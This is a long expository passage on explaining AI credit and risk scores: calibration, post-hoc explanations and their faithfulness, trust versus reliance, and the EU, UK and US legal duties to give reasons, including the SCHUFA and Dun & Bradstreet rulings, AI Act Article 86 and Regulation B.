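# Explaining probabilistic AI decisions in regulated settings, and whether explanations build trust

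## What there is to explain when an AI system outputs a probability

Banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and public offices use statistical models to estimate probabilities about individual people, such as the chance that a borrower will default, that a patient will return to hospital within a month, or that a claim is fraudulent. Staff or software then turn the estimate into a decision. An explanation describes how the estimate or the decision was reached. In many of these settings the law entitles the person to an explanation, and financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models behind their critical decisions. Many people also expect explanations to build trust in AI. Insurance supervisors, for instance, call explainability key to that trust, according to *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues for the Bank for International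 Settlements.

The duty to explain decisions is older than most AI models. When the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, the accompanying report said that making lenders explain refusals would reduce discrimination and show applicants where their credit standing fell short (quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) traces research on explaining opaque models, now called explainable AI (XAI), from the 1990s, when computer scientists extracted if-then rules from them, to the methods of 2016 and 2017 that give every input a weight. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gave people rights over solely automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of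 Justice held that these rights include an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### From the data to the decision

A lender might refuse any applicant whose predicted chance of default is 15% or more. If an applicant's predicted chance is 24%, the lender refuses the loan. An explanation could cover four things: the data about the applicant, the predicted probability, the threshold, and the decision that results from comparing the probability with the threshold.

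FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) is a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, with text dating from 2007. It describes how a traditional lender builds such a system. The modeller collects past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, along with about 750 rejected applications. The definition of "bad" is already a choice, and for ordinary borrowers it often means 90 days or more behind on payments. The modeller may start with hundreds of characteristics, keeps the few that best predict the outcome, and assigns points to each possible answer. The points add up to a score, and a further step converts the score into a default rate. Management then picks the cut-off.

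An applicant who asks "why?" could be asking about any of these. The data may be wrong, for example. According to the FDIC manual, some banks have not reported customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus. A scoring model might then substitute the customer's highest past balance for the limit, which makes the customer appear to be using far more of the available credit than they are. Learning which record the lender used would help this customer more than any explanation of the model's mathematics, which would not reveal the error.

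Why the probability is 24% is a question about the model, and an ambiguous one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) distinguishes what a characteristic contributes to the score from the additional information it supplies about default. The contribution also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

Why 15%, on the other hand, is a question about the lender's business. Suppose the lender gains *G* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on one that goes bad. Lending to someone with default probability *p* pays on average when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so the break-even threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*). A threshold of 15% fits a lender that loses about 5.7 times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. If a higher interest rate brought that ratio down to 3, the threshold would rise to 25% and our applicant would get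 the loan, with the same file and the same score. (Real lenders also weigh marketing costs, service costs and their appetite for risk, so this is a sketch.)

The reasons for the refusal can differ from the reasons for the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that an input with a large effect on a prediction may have no effect on the decision. Suppose a recent job change added 5 percentage points to the applicant's 24% score, and existing debts added 10. The lender would still have refused the applicant at 19%, without the job change, but would have said yes at 14%, without the debts. Both facts help explain the score, but only the debts were enough on their own to change the decision.

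### What 24% means

A model is well calibrated if the outcomes it predicts at 24% happen about 24% of the time. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a more general definition. Write *p*ᵢ for the prediction about person *i*, and *y*ᵢ for what happened, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The predictions are calibrated on a set of people if

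Σ *p*ᵢ = Σ *y*ᵢ,

that is, if the predictions add up to the number of defaults. For 100 applicants who all score 24%, the left side is 24, so about 24 would default and about 76 would repay.

So the lender is refusing a group of people most of whom would have repaid. This isn't necessarily a mistake, given what a default costs, but it limits what any explanation can establish. If the typical applicant's risk is 8%, for example, heavy debts may explain why this applicant scored 24%. But they are no reason to believe that this applicant would default, since by the model's estimate, repayment is about three times as likely as default. Fernández-Loría and colleagues likewise write that refusing credit "is not the same (at all)" as saying that the person will default.

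According to Höltgen, calibration concerns how many events will occur, not which ones. That is useful to someone who cares equally about each event in the set. A lender with thousands of similar loans is roughly in that position because it can predict its total losses without knowing which borrowers will default, whereas an applicant is concerned with only one loan.

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing between applicants. If 10% of all applicants default, a model that gives everyone 10% is perfectly calibrated overall. A model can also rank people in the right order but attach the wrong rates to them. The FDIC manual gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chart predicts 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score when the bank is actually seeing 5 in 20. For our lender, those rates of 5% and 25% would fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

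Attaching the number to one person raises a deeper difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that to estimate Alice's risk we look up the rate in some group she belongs to, but she belongs to many groups at once. Suppose that 24% of people with our applicant's debts and income default, but only 12% of those who have also lived at one address for ten years, as this applicant has. A lender that records addresses would approve the loan and one that doesn't would refuse it, even though both models could be well calibrated. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) adds that, unless prediction is perfect, everyone belongs to some groupings in which the scores are calibrated and others in which they are not. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys the main interpretations of probability and concludes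 that individual risk remains "highly problematic" philosophically, though still useful in practice if we remember that the value is relative to the information used. The 24% is therefore the applicant's risk given this model and these data, and there may be no further fact about what the risk "really" is.

Even the claim about groups is hard to check in this case. A lender learns whether people repay only by lending to them, so it has little or no repayment data on applicants above its risk cut-off. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used a rare dataset that includes such applicants. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of delinquency, against 39% of the loans accepted through its normal process.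 A model trained only on accepted borrowers may therefore underestimate the risk of lending to everyone else, as it did in the researchers' simulations.

Lenders commonly fill the gap by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. A more principled statistical correction requires a variable that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on who was accepted. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable one in either of two credit-scoring applications, and argues that this was inevitable because a lender trying to predict default will already be using whatever predicts it. The figure of 76 in 100 therefore depends on the model being well calibrated, and for refused applicants the lender usually has to assume this without full evidence.

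### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read from it how each output came about. One example is the points table in the FDIC manual. Anyone with the table and the application form can add up the points and see which answers lowered the score. However, a readable model does not always explain the decision, because a lender may combine several models or use the probability to calculate expected profit. In those cases, the table explains only part of the decision.

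A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Organisations use one when the model is a black box, either because it is too complex for a person to follow or because its owner keeps its workings secret. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a bank's fraud detector that combines 250 decision trees and uses 87 inputs. A patient person could follow any one tree, but not the combined effect of all 250. Because the explanation comes from outside the model, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model did, and an explanation can be fluent and sensible without being faithful.

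*GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, points out that neither kind automatically gives people what they need. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no agreed meaning of "explainability". US agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines it as enabling the people affected to understand the outcome. A bank could meet the US definition with a technical file that applicants couldn't understand.

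### Who needs the explanation

The applicant needs to understand the refusal, correct any false data and contest the decision if it seems wrong. The explanation therefore has to say, in ordinary language, which facts the lender used and which ones mattered. It also has to come in a form the applicant can use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that in India the reader may be reading in a second language on a basic phone.

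A human reviewer needs to know when to overrule the model. Some banks send scores near the cut-off to a loan officer for a second look. If the applicant's debts are real, it helps the officer little to learn that they raised the score. It would be more useful to learn that the model had no data on the applicant's new salary. Officers can't overrule the model freely, because according to the FDIC manual, a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off at all. In the fraud detector above, about 29% of the transactions the model flags are legitimate, so analysts need explanations that help them make correct overrides faster. The same bank's compliance officers want tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct any blocking decision later.

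Those officers' needs are closer to those of the validator, who tests the model for the bank, and the supervisor, who oversees the bank for the state. Both look for faults, many of which can't be seen in a single case. One refusal may look reasonable even if the model underprices a class of risks or disadvantages a protected group. So they need documentation, test results and default rates at each level of the score, in far more technical detail than a customer would want.

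A court has to decide whether the organisation met its legal duties, including whether the reasons it gave were the real ones. To do this, the court may need to see material that the applicant can't. Under the GDPR, a company cannot refuse all explanation by claiming trade secrets. It must give the material it says is secret to the court or the supervisory authority, which then decides how much the applicant receives.

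### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the person's behaviour, in particular whether they follow the system's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

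A user's trust is calibrated when it is higher where the system is more likely to be right. ("Model calibration" is a property of the model, not the user.) The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on operators of automated equipment. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that, in this tradition, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an explanation raised trust in good and bad models alike, the added trust would not be warranted.

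More trust is not in itself a success. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound. If persuasive explanations lead the officer to accept all 100, 20 bad recommendations get through. An officer who rejected exactly those 20 would show less trust but make better decisions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines the goal as helping users recognise when a system is unreliable and adjust, whatever happens to average trust. Whether explanations achieve this is disputed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the belief that they do among the field's false assumptions and cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

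When a model outputs a probability, it is not obvious what counts as a "wrong" recommendation. If our applicant would have repaid, the model has not erred, because its estimate implies that 76 in 100 such applicants will repay. No officer can identify those 76 from the information the model already had, but an officer can notice a false entry or a missing fact.

The applicant has no advice to follow or reject and can only accept the refusal or contest it. If the 24% is based on a stranger's unpaid debt that was recorded in the applicant's file by mistake, an explanation that satisfies the applicant increases their trust, but they lose the loan because they don't contest the error.

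## When European and British law requires reasons for an automated decision

An applicant who scores 24% and is refused needs to know the reasons before they can contest the decision. In the European Union they can look to the GDPR, the AI Act and the new Consumer Credit Directive, and in the United Kingdom to an amended version of the GDPR. These laws overlap, but they differ in when they apply and what the lender has to reveal. Some apply only if software made the decision alone, and some only if the applicant asks.

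### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the regulation but is not binding by itself, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

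In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle (CJEU, 2023), so applicants do not have to invoke it, even though it is worded as a "right". A lender whose software refuses everyone at 15% or above therefore breaks the law unless one of the exceptions applies.

Articles 13 and 14 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to tell people unprompted that it takes such decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h), it must also tell anyone who asks, normally within a month. In both cases it must supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and expected consequences for the person. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, not in the articles.

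Organisations are clearly required to describe the logic only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If a loan officer weighs the file and makes the actual decision, the applicant may have no right to that description. But anyone can demand a copy of their personal data, however the organisation reached its decision. This right may be more useful to the applicant with a stranger's unpaid debt on file, because the copy would show the debt and Article 16 would entitle them to a correction.

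### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before the GDPR took effect, Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the law would in practice create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could ask, for example, whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely.

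Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a paper on the GDPR. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. For our lender, the first would cover which facts the model uses and roughly how much each one counts, and the second would cover why this applicant scored 24%. They argued that the GDPR required only the first. Controllers must give the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they collect or obtain the data, usually before there is any decision to explain, and Article 15 repeats the same wording. The phrase "envisaged consequences" in these articles also refers to future effects rather than past decisions. The drafting history supported this reading, since the European Parliament had wanted an explanation of the decision in the binding text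 and the negotiators left it in the recital.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that this reading was too narrow. The information has to be meaningful to the affected person, who usually has no technical training. They proposed judging it by its use, and said it should at least enable the person to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining a particular decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, a full account of the system and the applicant's data are enough to work out the decision.

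Their point about the two kinds holds well for a points table, where applicants can add up their own scores. It helps much less with a system like the 250-tree fraud detector, because a complete account of that system would contain the answer in a form no customer could use. Their argument about purpose was stronger, and the Court later adopted a similar one.

### When a score is itself a decision

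The *SCHUFA* case concerned who has to explain an automated decision. SCHUFA is a German company that sells scores estimating, for instance, how likely a person is to repay a loan. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave similarly. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

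This could have left OQ without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA could argue that Article 15(1)(h) didn't apply to it because it had made no decision. The lender had made the decision, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court regarded this as a gap in legal protection and closed it by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on the result in choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

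"Strongly" has no numerical definition. The Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) also emphasizes how much the ruling depends on that finding. Suppose our lender buys its 24% figure from a credit bureau. If the lender refuses almost everyone at 15% or above, the bureau has taken a decision and owes the applicant an explanation. If loan officers regularly approve people above the cut-off after looking at their payslips, the bureau has a better case that it has not taken a decision. If a lender calculates its own scores and an officer signs every refusal without reading it, the signature probably won't help the lender much, although *SCHUFA* concerned a score passed between two companies and did not settle that case.

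The ruling also threatened the bureau's business more directly, because if the score is a decision, producing it is unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court had said that only a national provision on scoring could authorise it, and seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether it was compatible.

### What the explanation must contain

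*SCHUFA* left open what the person must be told. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator in Austria refused CK the contract because an automated assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, evidently contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

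An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already complied, even though the company had provided nothing more since the ruling. CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

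The Court of Justice settled the old scholarly dispute by holding that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. Its main argument was that people can't effectively use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. It also compared language versions of the GDPR. The English text has "logic", while the Czech and Polish versions use words closer to "procedure" and "principles", and the Court included both ideas in its definition.

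The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied". This addresses CK's complaint that she had received an explanation of a different calculation. If the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one, the company must explain the difference. The explanation must therefore be faithful, in the sense used earlier, and a clear, plausible explanation of a different calculation would not comply.

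Sending CK the formula would not be enough either. The Court ruled out both "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even when the process is complex, the company must explain it in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is a fair summary of the judgment as a whole, although the release is not binding.

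The Court said that the Austrian court could, for example, find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Our lender could write that, without the existing debts, it would have predicted a 14% chance of default and approved the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed, with Chris Russell, as a way to inform people without revealing the model's internal workings. (A later section covers how to compute one.) The Court did not require this kind of explanation, however, and did not say which changes to mention when any of several would have been enough.

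The two judgments are difficult to apply together because a bureau that sells scores may not know each client's threshold. Without it, the bureau can explain how different data would have changed the score, but not what would have turned a refusal into an approval. The applicant would probably need the lender's threshold as well, and it is unclear whether the bureau has a duty to find it out.

This judgment is also the source of the trade-secret rule described earlier, under which an authority or a court decides how much of the allegedly secret material the person sees. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a law, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance. The same procedure covers other people's data, such as the list of scores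 the expert wanted. CK may therefore never be able to rerun the calculation herself, and may have to depend on an official to check that the explanation is true.

This protection is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that CK had received too little information and the Court's decision on what she was entitled to.

### Decisions in which a human takes part

Many lenders, employers and public offices have a staff member make the final decision, partly to stay outside Article 22. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is aimed at such cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, even if the decision is not solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety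 or fundamental rights.

The Act requires the deployer, meaning the organisation using the system under its own authority, to give the explanation, so a lender that buys a model would have to explain its own decision. Article 86 covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The list includes assessing creditworthiness, recruiting and managing workers, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits. Annex III exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit, so a customer whose payment the 250-tree detector blocked would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Car insurance is not on the list either. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under a different part of the Act, which Article 86 does not cover.

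The explanation has two objects: the AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision. For the role, our lender might say that a model estimated the chance of default, that an officer saw the estimate together with the application, and that officers may approve applicants above 15% only with a written reason. The main elements would be the 24%, the 15%, the debts and whatever the officer added. This differs from what the GDPR requires. A deployer could perhaps comply while saying little about how the model turned debts into a probability, but it could not leave out what the human did. (Articles 13 and 14 of the Act deal with what deployers and human overseers must themselves be able to understand.)

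Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR instead. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still leaves the GDPR intact.

It is unclear when the right begins. The Act as first adopted had a general start date of 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, moved the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, which suggests that its start date did not move. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules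 apply. An applicant can therefore count on the right only from December 2027, but a lender would be wise to prepare for requests before then.

### Consumer credit

This uncertainty has mattered less for ordinary borrowers since 20 November 2026, when the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, began to apply through national laws. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

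Article 18 of the directive applies where a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, a much lower threshold than "solely". A lender whose officer reviews every file must still comply if a model produced the 24% figure. If the consumer asks, the lender must give a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

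Some of the duties don't depend on a request. The lender must tell an applicant without undue delay that it has refused the application and, where relevant, that it used automated processing. If it refused because of a credit database search, it must also give the search result and identify the database. The applicant with the stranger's debt would then know which database to check, even before asking how the model works.

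The directive does not define what counts as a sufficient account of the "logic", and the Court has interpreted only the similar words in the GDPR. A lender probably could not satisfy the directive with a formula that fails under the GDPR. An explanation that meets the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard and includes a sentence on what the officer did should largely satisfy all three EU laws.

### The United Kingdom

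The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Significant decisions made by software alone were generally prohibited, but organisations may now make them on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Strict conditions remain where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records.

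In exchange, the organisation must have safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision, even if they don't ask for it, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result when judging this. An officer who approves whatever the model recommends is therefore unlikely to be meaningfully involved.

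The UK version of Article 15(1)(h) still entitles people who ask to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, even if a short notice might satisfy the duty to provide "information about the decision", a looser phrase than "explanation". British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*, but neither binds them because the Court of Justice decided both after Brexit. A British applicant can therefore argue for the kind of explanation the Court of Justice requires, but can't be sure of getting it.

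### Proposals to change Article 22

The EU may loosen its own rule, Article 22, which the European Commission proposed rewriting in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also change when an automated decision counts as necessary for a contract. A lender relying on that exception can currently face the objection that an officer could have made the same decision, but under the proposal that objection would fail. EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit and employment, and that human intervention risks becoming a formality.

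The member states have resisted part of this. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, appears to restore the wording "right not to be subject", but its recitals keep the looser test of necessity. It also retains the applicant's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Another change would affect requests for explanations, because controllers could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if they could show that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. An applicant who only wants to understand a refused loan should have little to fear from this, but a reluctant company could use it as another ground to dispute the request.

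None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks can start only once the Parliament has agreed its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to do so in February. Until the two agree on a text, Article 22 still applies as the Court interpreted it.

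### Which duty applies

If software alone refuses someone in the EU a €5,000 loan in December 2026, that person can use both the GDPR and the consumer credit rules. If a loan officer really made the decision, the consumer credit rules still apply, and the GDPR's duty to explain may apply to a credit bureau whose score determined the outcome. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read a model's ranking would usually have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, so their right to an explanation would depend on the disputed date when that article starts to apply.

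| Rule | Only for solely automated decisions? | Must the person ask? | What the organisation must say | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes | No | That it takes automated decisions, with meaningful information about their logic, significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, but this includes a score on which a third party draws strongly | Yes | How it actually used the person's data to reach the result, in concise and plain terms | May 2018 |
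| AI Act, Article 86 | No, but only for Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure | Yes | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | December 2027 at the latest, arguably August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, explanation | No | Yes | How it assessed creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
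| Consumer Credit Directive, notice of refusal | No | No | That it refused the credit, whether it used automated processing, and the result of any database search behind the refusal | 20 November 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Yes, meaning no meaningful human involvement | No | Information about the decision | February 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes | Yes | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | May 2018, as part of the original GDPR |

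## When law in the United States and elsewhere requires reasons for an automated decision

If a US lender refuses the applicant who scored 24%, it must give reasons, whether software, a loan officer or both made the decision. It doesn't matter whether the decision was solely automated, which is a major question in European law. But this duty covers only credit. A person who is refused a job or a flat has to rely on a patchwork of state laws and narrower federal ones, and a person who loses a public job may be able to rely on the Constitution.

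### What a US lender must tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons for any "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an existing account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The details are in Regulation B, which is written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that also publishes an official commentary on it. According to the commentary on notices, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant once it has all the information it normally considers. The lender can state its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they may ask for them. If the lender doesn't state its reasons in the notice, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

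There is a gap for people who receive a worse offer. If the lender offers our applicant a smaller or dearer loan and the applicant accepts it, Regulation B doesn't count this as an adverse action, so the lender owes no reasons under it. (The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a separate notice for some borrowers who get worse terms because of their credit report.)

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reason or reasons. A lender can't say only that it followed its internal standards, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your predicted chance of default was above 15%" would therefore not comply, even though it describes exactly how the lender decided. The lender has to name the facts about the applicant that produced the score. Regulation B doesn't entitle the applicant to learn the 24% figure itself.

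The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a duty of faithfulness. The lender must disclose any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

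However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess the direction there, but "number of credit accounts" could mean too many or too few. Our applicant might learn from the notice that existing debts mattered, but not whether paying off a tenth of them would be enough. In this respect, US law requires less than the EU's Court of Justice did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the company had to explain how it had used the person's data.

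### Which reasons count as the principal ones

Regulation B lets the lender choose a method for picking the principal reasons, and the choice can change which reasons the lender reports. For scoring systems, the commentary describes two methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

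Suppose our lender used a points table with three factors and a pass mark of 90, and the applicant scored 57. With some invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 20 | 38 | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 25 | 10 | 28 | 13 |
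| Length of credit history | 22 | 28 | 6 | 50 | 28 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares the applicant with those who just passed, it will list "existing debts" and "time in current job". If it compares the applicant with all applicants, it will list "length of credit history" first and "existing debts" second. The commentary allows either comparison. The first pair is probably more useful to someone who wants to know what separated them from the people who got a loan. The applicant is 33 points short of the pass mark, and a credit history like that of the people who just passed would have added only 6 points.

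The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. The two methods can disagree, so lenders have considerable latitude. Neither method requires the reasons to be decisive, so a lender could list the debts along with the job change from the earlier example, which made no difference to the refusal.

Both methods assume that every factor has its own points and that the points add up. Many machine-learning models have no such points, so the lender must first find a way to divide the score among the inputs. (A later section covers how lenders do this.)

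When a person takes part in the decision, the reasons a US lender gives must reflect how the decision was made. If the model alone caused the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the application passed the model but an officer refused it, they must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored some of the same facts. If the lender refers a borderline score to an officer who then refuses the loan, the commentary requires reasons from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. Having an officer sign every refusal therefore does not reduce the lender's duty to give reasons.

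### Key factors behind a credit score

A refused applicant may also receive a second, similar list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in taking adverse action must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, plus a fifth if the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit was also a key factor. If the lender relied on information from a credit bureau, it must also say so and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

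These key factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. Suppose a bureau scores our applicant slightly low because of a short credit history. The lender's model combines that score with income and debts, and predicts a 24% chance of default mainly because of the debts. The credit history is then the key factor in the score, but the debts are the principal reason for the refusal. The commentary states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Telling the applicant that the lender obtained and used a credit report does not satisfy it either. If the report showed overdue debts and the lender refused the loan because of them, the lender must say so in the notice.

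In the *SCHUFA* case, neither the bureau nor the lender would have explained the score. US law instead requires the lender to pass on the factors behind the score and give its own reasons, whether or not the bureau's score was itself a decision. The credit-report notice also helps the applicant whose file lists a stranger's unpaid debt find the mistake.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

Most of this commentary was written with points tables in mind. The CFPB addressed more complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concluding that ECOA does not permit lenders to use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It also concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB described post-hoc explanations as approximations and said that lenders must be able to validate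 their accuracy, which might not be possible for less interpretable models.

In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when the listed reasons were not accurate or specific.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency's own list, shows that it withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day and gave its reasons in CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting back its enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on guidance that was never binding. According to the notice, many past documents misread the law, but it does not single out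 these two. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal probably changed the lender's legal duty very little, because the 2022 circular mostly quoted passages of the regulation and its commentary that remain in force. A lender that can't tell which factors its model scored can hardly "accurately describe" them. Under the regulation's appendix, ticking the closest reason on a form is not enough if the lender didn't use that reason.

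What lenders and applicants have lost is an explicit federal statement about post-hoc explanations, which the commentary on notices never mentions. A court would now have to infer from the general duty of accuracy that lenders must validate them. (Guidance for banks on managing model risk, covered in the next section, pushes in the same direction.)

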